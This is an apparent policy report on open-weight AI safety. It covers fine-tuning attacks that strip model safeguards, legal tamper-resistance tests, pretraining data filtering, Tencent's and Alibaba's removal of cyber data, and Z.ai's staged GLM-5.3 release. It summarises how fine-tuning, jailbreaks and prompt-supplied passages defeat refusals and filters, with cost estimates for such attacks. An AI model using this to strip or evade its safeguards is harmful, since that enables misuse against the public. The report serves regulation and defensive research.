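Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, studied what happens when an attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. They repeated this at three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning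 rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

The one notable exception was a defence called VAA, which kept Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model was less capable from the start, with 42.5 percent accuracy on general tests compared with 66.4 percent for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues used only one random seed per run, and Qi and colleagues had shown how much seeds can matter, so the result needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

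Neither group tested models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used this approach, which Casper considers much more resistant.

### What a testable requirement would have to specify

Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so no developer could meet a law that required "tamper-resistant" models without limiting the tampering they must resist. Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A rule for models could similarly specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand.

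| Element | What the rule would specify |
|---|---|
| Attacker budget | Total computing cost, number of tries, and the attacker's expertise and data |
| Attack classes | Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data, editing weights without training, altering internal states, and jailbreaks |
| Harm measure | A test of dangerous ability, the highest score allowed after an attack, and the use of the worst result |
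| Permitted loss of usefulness | How much general ability the model can lose before the attack counts as a failure |

Training steps are a poor unit for the budget, because a step can involve any number of examples. The 1,000-step attacks in Qi and colleagues' reruns used up to 64,000 examples, while the 3,375 steps in Zloczower and colleagues' runs used 27,000, counting repeats. The amount of computation is easier to compare. The budget also has to cover repeated attempts, which were enough on their own to defeat TAR and RepNoise.

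The list of attack classes needs to include more than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate prompts or internal states with far fewer resources. A safeguard that resisted only fine-tuning could pass a test limited to fine-tuning and still provide little protection.

StrongREJECT is useful for comparing defences, but it doesn't measure whether a convincing answer would help someone build a weapon. A rule about severe harm would need tests of relevant skills, such as OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss. Evaluators should also run the same attack on an undefended copy, to check that the attack works and measure how much protection the defence adds.

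The limit on how much usefulness a model can lose in an attack prevents evaluators from counting a broken model as dangerous. When Hossain and colleagues removed their 10 percent limit, Qwen3-8B appeared very harmful after one attack, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59 to 18 percent. The law has less reason to limit the usefulness a model loses when its developer adds the safeguard, because the developer bears that loss and can decide whether the model is still worth publishing.

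Outsiders should run the tests, or at least repeat them. Hossain and colleagues, citing a review by Casper and colleagues, note that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best methods resist several hundred.

### Attack cost as a share of training cost

A law could set the attacker's budget as a share of what the model cost to train. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on computing to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The law requires its safeguards to withstand any attack costing up to 0.1 percent of that, or $10,000. If a token costs about the same to process in fine-tuning as in the original training, the attack's share of the training cost is

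share = (tries × examples × passes × tokens per example) ÷ training tokens

An attack like the one by Zloczower and colleagues makes three passes over 9,000 examples. At an assumed 500 tokens per example, one try takes 13.5 million tokens, or 0.000135 percent of the training, and costs $13.50. Forty tries, the number of settings in TamperBench, would take 540 million tokens, or 0.0054 percent, and cost $540. Real attacks would cost more, because attackers also pay for data and staff and small jobs use hardware less efficiently. But the legal budget in this example is about 18 times the computing cost of all 40 tries, and existing defences mostly fail against attacks smaller than that budget allows.

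A drawback of using a percentage is that an attacker's resources do not depend on what the developer spent. If better methods let the developer train the same model for $1 million, the safeguards would only have to resist a $1,000 attack, though the model would be just as dangerous. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which would be at least 10 percent of the original training cost in this example. A law could avoid this problem by using the percentage or a fixed sum, whichever is larger.

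A regulator would also need to consider who is responsible for larger modifications. Under the EU's rules, someone who alters a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the developer's test covered only modifications using up to 0.1 percent of that compute, those using between 0.1 percent and a third would not be tested, and the people making them would not count as providers.

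Any limit will also become outdated. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out that an attacker may have an AI model to help engineer a way around a safeguard. An attack that takes a skilled team today might then take one person and some rented hardware. Regulators can raise the standard for new models, but published weights will keep their old safeguards.

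### A requirement that no method yet meets

The case against such a requirement is that it would amount to a ban. No method in these evaluations reliably withstands a well-chosen attack on a modest budget without making the model much less useful, so a developer of a capable model could not comply even by spending more money or hiring better engineers. Mozilla and its co-signatories complained that SB 1047 made developers certify outcomes they could not responsibly certify. Under this requirement, a developer would already know that its model was likely to fail. A ban could also slow safety research, since the studies by Qi, Hossain and Zloczower and their colleagues all relied on downloadable models.

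One reply is to apply the requirement only to models above a threshold of dangerous capability. This works if the legal test is based on what the model can do after an attack and doesn't require a particular safeguard. A small translation model would then pass with no special protection. By OpenAI's account, gpt-oss would also pass if the test used the company's High threshold.

Above the threshold, the requirement would still ban publication until someone finds a safeguard that works, and its supporters should say so. That is a reasonable outcome for a model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, because the lack of a working safeguard also makes publication more dangerous. For less serious harms, the benefits of open weights may justify accepting that some users will strip the safeguards.

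Supporters can also argue that a requirement would give companies a commercial reason to research durable safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues believe that progress is possible and would give regulators a valuable tool. Casper says the field needs reviving but is optimistic about new methods. The effect of a law is harder to predict, because a company could comply by keeping its weights private and selling access to a hosted model, which is easier than inventing a durable safeguard. Companies that did invest might design their defences to pass the official test, so evaluators would need to keep some attacks secret and change them regularly.

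A law could instead require widely used models to keep most of their safeguards through ordinary customisation, a more modest standard that might be achievable sooner. Honest users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident, and some defences reduce this problem. In TamperBench, fine-tuning on harmless data raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harm score to 0.35, but only to 0.26 with a defence called CRL, which had almost no effect on the model's general ability. The standard would help a business adapting a model for customer service, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the safeguards.

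## Removing hazardous knowledge or skills before release

Fine-tuning defeats most safeguards because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Some developers instead try to keep a model from learning it, usually by filtering the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training. An attacker who strips the refusals from such a model still has to teach it the missing subject. Tests on fairly small models suggest that this approach works well for biological knowledge. It is less suited to hacking skills, although Tencent and Alibaba said in November 2026 that they had used it for those too.

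### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. Methods for making a finished model unlearn something have mostly had the same weakness.

To undo the filtering, an attacker has to find the missing documents and train the model on them. Nothing prevents this, since a model can learn later whatever it could have learned in pretraining. Filtering protects only through the time and money this takes, so the protection depends on how much the filter removed and how easily an attacker can get that material. Filtering also requires control of the training from the start, so a company that adapts another developer's model cannot use it.

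### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025. They wanted models that knew little about weapons-relevant biology but were otherwise normal. Their full filter had two stages.

1. A keyword search. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Training documents that contained hardly any of these terms stayed in without further checks. This cleared about 92 percent of the pretraining documents very cheaply.
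2. A classifier. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and removed those it judged hazardous, so that ordinary biology could stay.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8 percent of those in pretraining and 9 percent of those in a shorter, more specialised final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5 percent of the documents there.

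The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension in the filtered models. They measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, but had to change the test because a model that always picks the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original. In a harder version, where the model rates each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

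They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text | No effect | Safeguard soon fails |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology, up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance throughout | Safeguard fails much sooner |
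| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Some resistance | More resistance |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | No protection | Resists |
| Fine-tuning combined with such a passage | Fails | Fails |

Models with both defences resisted sample questions and changes to their internal states better than models with filtering alone, but they also failed against the combined attack.

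Against fine-tuning alone, filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as the post-training defences did. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.055 percent of the model's training data and roughly half the 0.1 percent budget in the legal example above. But these models were trained on little data by commercial standards. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the same attack would use only 0.003 percent as many tokens as the original training.

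The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost only around $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more. According to the paper, the main obstacle is likely to be getting good data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the paper suggests that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help.

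That is plausible for biological weapons, where the most dangerous knowledge is scarce and a novice cannot tell good material from bad. But only one person has to assemble the data. If that person shares the data or a model already trained on it, everyone else can restore the removed knowledge with almost no effort.

### Weaker and stronger results elsewhere

Anthropic's researchers had a more modest result the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models with and without it. At their chosen setting, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The filter therefore removed about a third of the model's advantage over the 25 percent that guessing scores:

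(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Filtering did not significantly worsen the model's general knowledge, coding or prose. But the filtered model kept two thirds of the advantage, and the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues left the effect of fine-tuning to future work, so their result is little evidence of how well the filter would work in an open-weight model.

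More precise methods may do better. Researchers from Anthropic and Stanford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. According to a summary of *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, this slowed a 1.8-billion-parameter model's learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in training compute, while preserving related fields. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with adjustments to the weights, made at intervals during pretraining, that worsened the model's predictions of medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model treated this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If that held for hazardous biology, an attacker would need much more text on the subject, which they can't simply rent as they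 can computing power.

All these models are far smaller than the ones regulators worry about. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence, from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, that filtering reduces performance on the removed subject more as models grow. The paper leaves open whether this holds for models of biological sequences, although developers already filter the training data for such models. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

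OpenAI's gpt-oss is a less encouraging example, since it matched o4-mini in biology despite its filtered training data. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways. Still, a large model may be able to use the ordinary science that a filter kept to work out some of what the filter removed.

### Knowledge supplied after release

Filtering training data cannot control what users later give the model to read. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with the relevant abstract in the prompt, and the models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages without the user's help.

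The researchers point out that a person with a search engine could also read the passage, so the model may add little. This is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long procedure that keeps going wrong, where a novice has the published instructions and needs help applying them.

Filtering sensitive material out of the training data is a stronger safeguard for a hosted model than for one with downloadable weights. A host could keep the material in a separate database that only trusted users may consult. Anyone who downloads the weights can connect the model to any database, including one that contains the filtered material.

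Filtering also seems to remove facts but not tendencies. Earlier studies discussed in *Deep Ignorance* removed toxic and generally harmful text, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

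### Why hacking is harder to remove

Much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding mistakes and testing corrections. Filtering the training data can remove tutorials on breaking into networks, but removing these skills would also remove most of what makes the model useful to programmers. Developers are also trying to correct the poor working habits that held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests, because doing so would benefit all users.

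Training data for cyber skills is also easier for an attacker to get. Hacking competitions publish their puzzles, and a computer can check whether a solution works. Someone retraining a filtered model could therefore let it practise on these puzzles without needing experts to write or mark them. No published experiment as large as the one in *Deep Ignorance* supports the same confidence in a filter for cyber skills.

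### What Tencent and Alibaba removed

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and published its weights on 20 November, under a licence that permits modification and commercial use. Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, report that the company limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive uses such as finding and fixing flaws. According to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*, Tencent had removed data on penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and exploiting vulnerabilities.

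Xataka's *Tencent acaba de lanzar una nueva IA* gives a different account. Citing Tencent's official announcement, it reports that Hy4 did learn reverse engineering and penetration testing, for analysis. Tencent may have sorted the material by its apparent purpose, but the same material can teach both analysis and attack. The company also kept data on writing proofs of concept, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real and attackers can develop into working exploits.

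Two of Tencent's own security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen, audited Hy4 and found no obvious offensive risk. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* qualifies this finding with "in the tested areas". Tencent published cyber and biology results in a system card, a document on the model's safety tests. Press accounts of the audits do not mention adversarial fine-tuning.

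Such an audit also needs to cover what the model can do with better tools, as Xuanwu's earlier work shows. In July, Tencent (2026) reported that the laboratory's system of cooperating agents, built on the open-weight model GLM-5.1, solved 84.0 percent of the tasks in a vulnerability benchmark. The same model had scored 68.7 percent with a general coding tool, so an attacker can gain about 15 percentage points without changing the weights.

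Tencent had already published an older version, Hy4 preview, in August. Its model card, *Hy4 Preview*, lists security experts among the staff who helped build the training data. If that data included offensive techniques, an attacker can still use the preview.

Alibaba made similar claims for Qwen4-Max, which it introduced on 16 November without publishing the weights. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that the company removed data meant to strengthen attacks and kept data on detecting, verifying and fixing vulnerabilities. Alibaba's in-house experts concluded that the model had become substantially better at defence and safer against offensive use. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that nobody had independently verified Alibaba's results.

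Outsiders cannot download Qwen4-Max and fine-tune it, so it is not yet urgent to know whether its filter would withstand fine-tuning. It will be if Alibaba uses the same filter for the smaller open-weight Qwen4 models it plans to release, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. The measures Alibaba described for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were added after the main training and would give a downloadable model little protection.

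Both companies had a commercial reason to advertise weaker attack skills. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the ban would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The reduction can still be real, but a company would benefit from claiming it even if fine-tuning reversed it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect.

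### What a regulator could check

A regulator could examine the filter, the training data or the finished model.

A filter can score well in tests and still fail in use, so a regulator that relies on test scores may approve one that does not work. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on sample documents written by an AI model, and the most accurate scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure. When they added it as a second step in the real filter, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the samples.

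Inspecting the data gives more direct evidence, but sampling has limits. If inspectors read *n* documents chosen at random and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95 percent confident that the hazardous share is below about

3 ÷ n

If inspectors read 10,000 documents and find none hazardous, up to 0.03 percent of the collection could still be hazardous. In a collection of 500 million documents, that is up to 150,000, six times as many as *Deep Ignorance* used for its attack. Inspectors would have to read about 61,000 documents to rule out a remainder as large as that attack set. A keyword search of the whole collection would be more efficient. The regulator would also need proof that the developer trained on this collection and did not teach the removed skills later, for example by having the model practise on hacking puzzles.

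The removed documents are themselves dangerous, because they are what an attacker needs to undo the filter. *Deep Ignorance* did not release its removed documents, as a precaution. Inspectors could examine such material on the developer's premises, but requiring developers to publish it would defeat the purpose of filtering it out.

*Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had judged the result. A developer could safely answer those questions in general terms without releasing the removed documents.

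The finished model is the easiest to check. A regulator could fine-tune it with a stated amount of data, give it search and good supporting software, and measure what it can do. This test would not show how much the filter contributed, because that requires a comparison with the same model trained without the filter, and few developers would pay to train a large model twice. But the regulator mainly needs to know how dangerous the model is after these modifications. Hy4's weights are public, so a regulator could test it without Tencent's cooperation, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

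## Z.ai's two-week delay of the GLM-5.3 weights

The first well-known staged release was of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It first published a version with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, but warned that people could fine-tune the model for harmful purposes. The nine-month rollout gave researchers time to study the weaker versions first. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai tried a much shorter delay with GLM-5.3, a model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them.

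### From announcement to download

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company said the model was now so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the ability "developed faster than we expected". Even if the speed surprised Z.ai, the company should have expected the model to improve at a skill it had chosen to train.

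Z.ai planned for selected security partners to evaluate the model first, in controlled settings. Its announcement, quoted by traeai, called this a "staged approach to release." Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. SemiAnalysis lists Z.ai's API, its coding plan and its programming tool ZCode as the initial ways to use the model. During the delay, Z.ai therefore kept all of a host's powers, including the ability to revoke access.

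Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Concordia AI co-wrote the 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, so he is not wholly neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary.

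Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), or on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3* by the technology firm noze. The repository record for *GLM-5.3* shows that people could download the files without applying for access, and Hugging Face later counted 410,074 downloads in a month. Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which the public had already been using under the name Ox Alpha.

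### The company's scores

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, and Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to the training it did afterwards. The figures below come from Z.ai, and Baptista and Chen noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified the results. Anthropic makes Fable 5, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
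|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws (percent) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working exploit (percent) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed out of 869, within 2 hours / 6 hours | 29 / 39 | 105 / 130 | 181 / 247 | 216 / 293 |

noze explains that Z.ai adjusted the time limits on ExploitGym for the speed of each model it ran, so they are not clock time. It adds that the scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this test came from elsewhere. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is about ten of 1,507 tasks in a single run, which is too small to mean much. The closed models lead by far more on the two exploitation tests.

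Open models already available were also fairly good at finding flaws. Kimi K3 scored 80.0 on CyberGym, but completed only 36 ExploitGym tasks within the shorter limit, compared with 105 for GLM-5.3. By these figures, the release did little to help attackers who use open models find flaws, but much more to help them exploit those flaws.

The shared base model also gives reason to be cautious about adversarial fine-tuning tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June, and further training from the same base raised the ExploitBench score by 30 points. When OpenAI tried several ways of improving gpt-oss at hacking, none added more than four points on its tests. A developer that ran a similar test on GLM-5.2 and found a similarly small gain would have badly underestimated what a well-equipped group could do with the model. Few attackers have training environments like Z.ai's, but other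 AI companies do, and some of them publish their weights.

### What came with the weights

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said at the launch that it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged in a post on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

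Z.ai had said it would spend the two weeks completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Its model card gives no results from those assessments and does not describe what changed before release. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. The same card documents the capability tests in detail, including the sampling settings and the websites the model could reach, and noze praises it for giving others enough information to repeat or contest the scores. Z.ai could have reported its safety work the same way, for example by giving the refusal rates on 14 August, on the day of release, and after fine-tuning.

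The GLM-5.3 licence closely follows the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell software. noze identifies one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it sells access to models, gives customers meaningful control over the inputs or the training, and belongs to a group with revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud hosts, but it doesn't cover smaller hosts or private users, and criminals would ignore it. GLM-5.3-Flash has the plain MIT licence.

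### What two weeks could give defenders

Working with Chinese security teams, Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SemiAnalysis. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. On the day of the announcement, 53 of the 2,436 were public:

53 ÷ 2,436 ≈ 2.2 percent

(2,436 − 53) ÷ 14 days ≈ 170 a day

Maintainers would have had to confirm, fix and disclose about 170 flaws a day to deal with the rest before the weights came out. The average project had nine flaws. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one, more than six times the length of Z.ai's delay.

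The number of public flaws is an imperfect measure of progress, because Z.ai may have reported many others privately and maintainers may already have fixed some. It also leaves out flaws that Z.ai never looked for, which anyone with the weights can now search for. According to SemiAnalysis, the flaws are 26.6 years old on average, and the oldest dates from 1981. Developers have often copied code that old into other programs, and each copy needs its own fix.

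Users then have to install the fixes. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI models help them exploit it faster. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Many organisations take longer than eight hours to update their computers, so a flaw could remain dangerous even if a maintainer fixed it within the two weeks.

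Two weeks gave partners enough time to try the model on their own systems and fix the most urgent flaws, and Z.ai enough time to learn from its logs how people misused the hosted version. The company also announced a programme that lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code. A volunteer maintainer who joined on the first day might have had time to fix one or two serious flaws before the weights were released.

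The lead held by closed models had already given some defenders more than two weeks to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow cyber tasks, and as one from November 2025 on longer tasks. Kumari reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. Two weeks adds roughly 12 percent to a four-month lead. But only vetted organisations could use the most capable closed models for hacking, so the extra two weeks mattered most to small projects without such access, which also had the fewest people to make use of the time.

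The delay also gave evaluators little time. Two weeks contain ten business days, and the EU's code, which Z.ai has not signed, recommends at least 20 for most evaluations. Z.ai may have started its own tests before the announcement. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its tests on 29 September. A delay of several months would have let Z.ai see both before deciding whether to release the weights.

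### Anthropic's tests of the published model

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's own models. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On an internal Anthropic test of taking control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 percent of the tasks and Mythos at 6 percent. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on that test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

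Both differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. Z.ai's own table shows a wider gap, partly because it compares GLM-5.3 with newer closed models and partly because its ExploitBench score counts partial progress.

The published model refused openly malicious requests in Anthropic's tests, so its safety training had some effect. But Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models. They also made an altered copy that lost most of its refusals but kept most of its ordinary performance. Kumari reports that other developers published altered copies within days of the launch.

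Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not publish its own models' weights, and Tom's Hardware notes that it is calling for regulation and considering a stock-market listing. Its findings on capability are still credible because they broadly match those of CAISI, which described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model up to that point. Its criticism that Z.ai's safeguards are unusually lax is less persuasive for the altered copy, since outside testers have removed the refusals from nearly every open-weight model they tried.

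At the launch, Z.ai had defended open access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools and that a few providers of closed models should not control them. Hugging Face is a good example. It used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after guardrails stopped American models from helping. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders.

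Cornelißen doubts that the release helps attackers as much as the headlines suggested. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes and loses noticeable quality. He argues that anyone who can afford the hardware to run that version could have paid $20 for a hosted model. The cost will deter casual users, but Cornelißen also notes that a group that can rent servers gains a model that no provider can cut off.

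### A staged path without a fixed date

In July, the month before Z.ai's announcement, Thinking Machines proposed that developers move toward open weights in stages, with no set timetable. Under the proposal, a developer might never publish the weights. Mira Murati, who leads the company, was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2.

Early access to the hosted model lets defenders find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build tools that detect attacks, and vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings under controlled conditions. Monitored public access lets the developer see what misuse people attempt while it can still stop them.

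Z.ai also began with selected partners and a hosted service, but it announced when it would release the weights before the partners had finished their evaluation. It could have extended the delay if the results had been bad, but the model card does not state what result would have made it do so. Under the Thinking Machines proposal, the developer would have to justify moving to the next stage and would consider whether other people's defences were ready as well as how the model behaved.

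Thinking Machines has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should pause a release or how to measure defenders' readiness. It planned to publish a more detailed framework, with conditions for stopping. The company sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service, so it has a commercial interest in a stage between API access and open weights.

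One possible measure of readiness is the share of known flaws that maintainers have fixed. If they had been able to fix ten of the flaws Z.ai reported each day, the 1,097 more serious ones would have taken about 110 days and the whole backlog about eight months. Meanwhile, another company might have published an equally capable model, which attackers could have used to find the remaining flaws.

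## Capability thresholds for publishing weights: DeepSeek, and Concordia AI with Z.ai

Z.ai set a date for publishing the GLM-5.3 weights without stating what test result would have made it hold them back. A developer with a capability threshold decides this in advance. Two Chinese documents from late 2026 contain thresholds designed for open weights. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Tse and colleagues argue that the measured capability at which a model counts as too dangerous should be lower if its developer plans to publish the weights. In December, DeepSeek posted a policy that sorts its models into three levels by comparing them with existing models. A company can make this comparison with ordinary benchmarks, but the level of capability the policy permits rises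 whenever other models improve.

### Four dimensions and four types of actor

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as a companion to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2026. Many rules in Framework 2.0 assume that the developer can decide who uses a model, monitor those users and withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues identify the rules that fail once the weights are public and suggest replacements. Their proposals cover only models that approach or match the most capable in some dangerous area, so that developers of ordinary open models face no extra burden.

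Framework 2.0 has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings. Tse and colleagues keep both. To judge how far below a red line an open-weight model must stay, they consider four dimensions of risk:

- Deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including the laws and oversight that apply there. For open weights, it could be a hospital, a bank or a private computer that nobody supervises.
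- Threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. This includes attackers, but also faults in the model and mistakes by the people running it.
- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible without safeguards. The skills that matter most are bottlenecks, whose absence would stop an attack. In OpenAI's biology tests, troubleshooting laboratory procedures looked like one.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It improves, for example, when companies that make DNA to order check the sequences customers ask for.

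Environment, threat and capability together determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that danger society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement rather than apply a separate threshold to each dimension. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could therefore be acceptable the next if defences improve. This is reasonable, but resilience is hard to judge for published weights because they reach every country on the same day. A developer that looked only at its home country's defences would overlook places with weaker ones.

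The people who might misuse a model differ in skill and resources. Ordinary users use published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools without changing the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single server with public software. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software that lets it carry out long tasks. Well-resourced actors have their own data, and as much money and computing power as a team that develops models. The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss falls between a professional team and a well-resourced actor.

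Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between these groups more important than any single group. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it. A developer that considers only what a typical user could do to a model would miss this risk.

### Why open weights reach the threshold sooner

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should cross a given threshold at a lower capability, as measured on the released version, than a hosted model would. One reason is that the developer of an open-weight model has to measure the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. Publication also removes the controls that would have stopped some attempts at misuse, and it makes the model available to all four types of actor at once, since the developer can't choose who uses it.

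They do not attach numbers to this, but a simple model shows how the argument works. Suppose that the expected number of severe incidents in a year is

N × (1 − f) × h(c + u)

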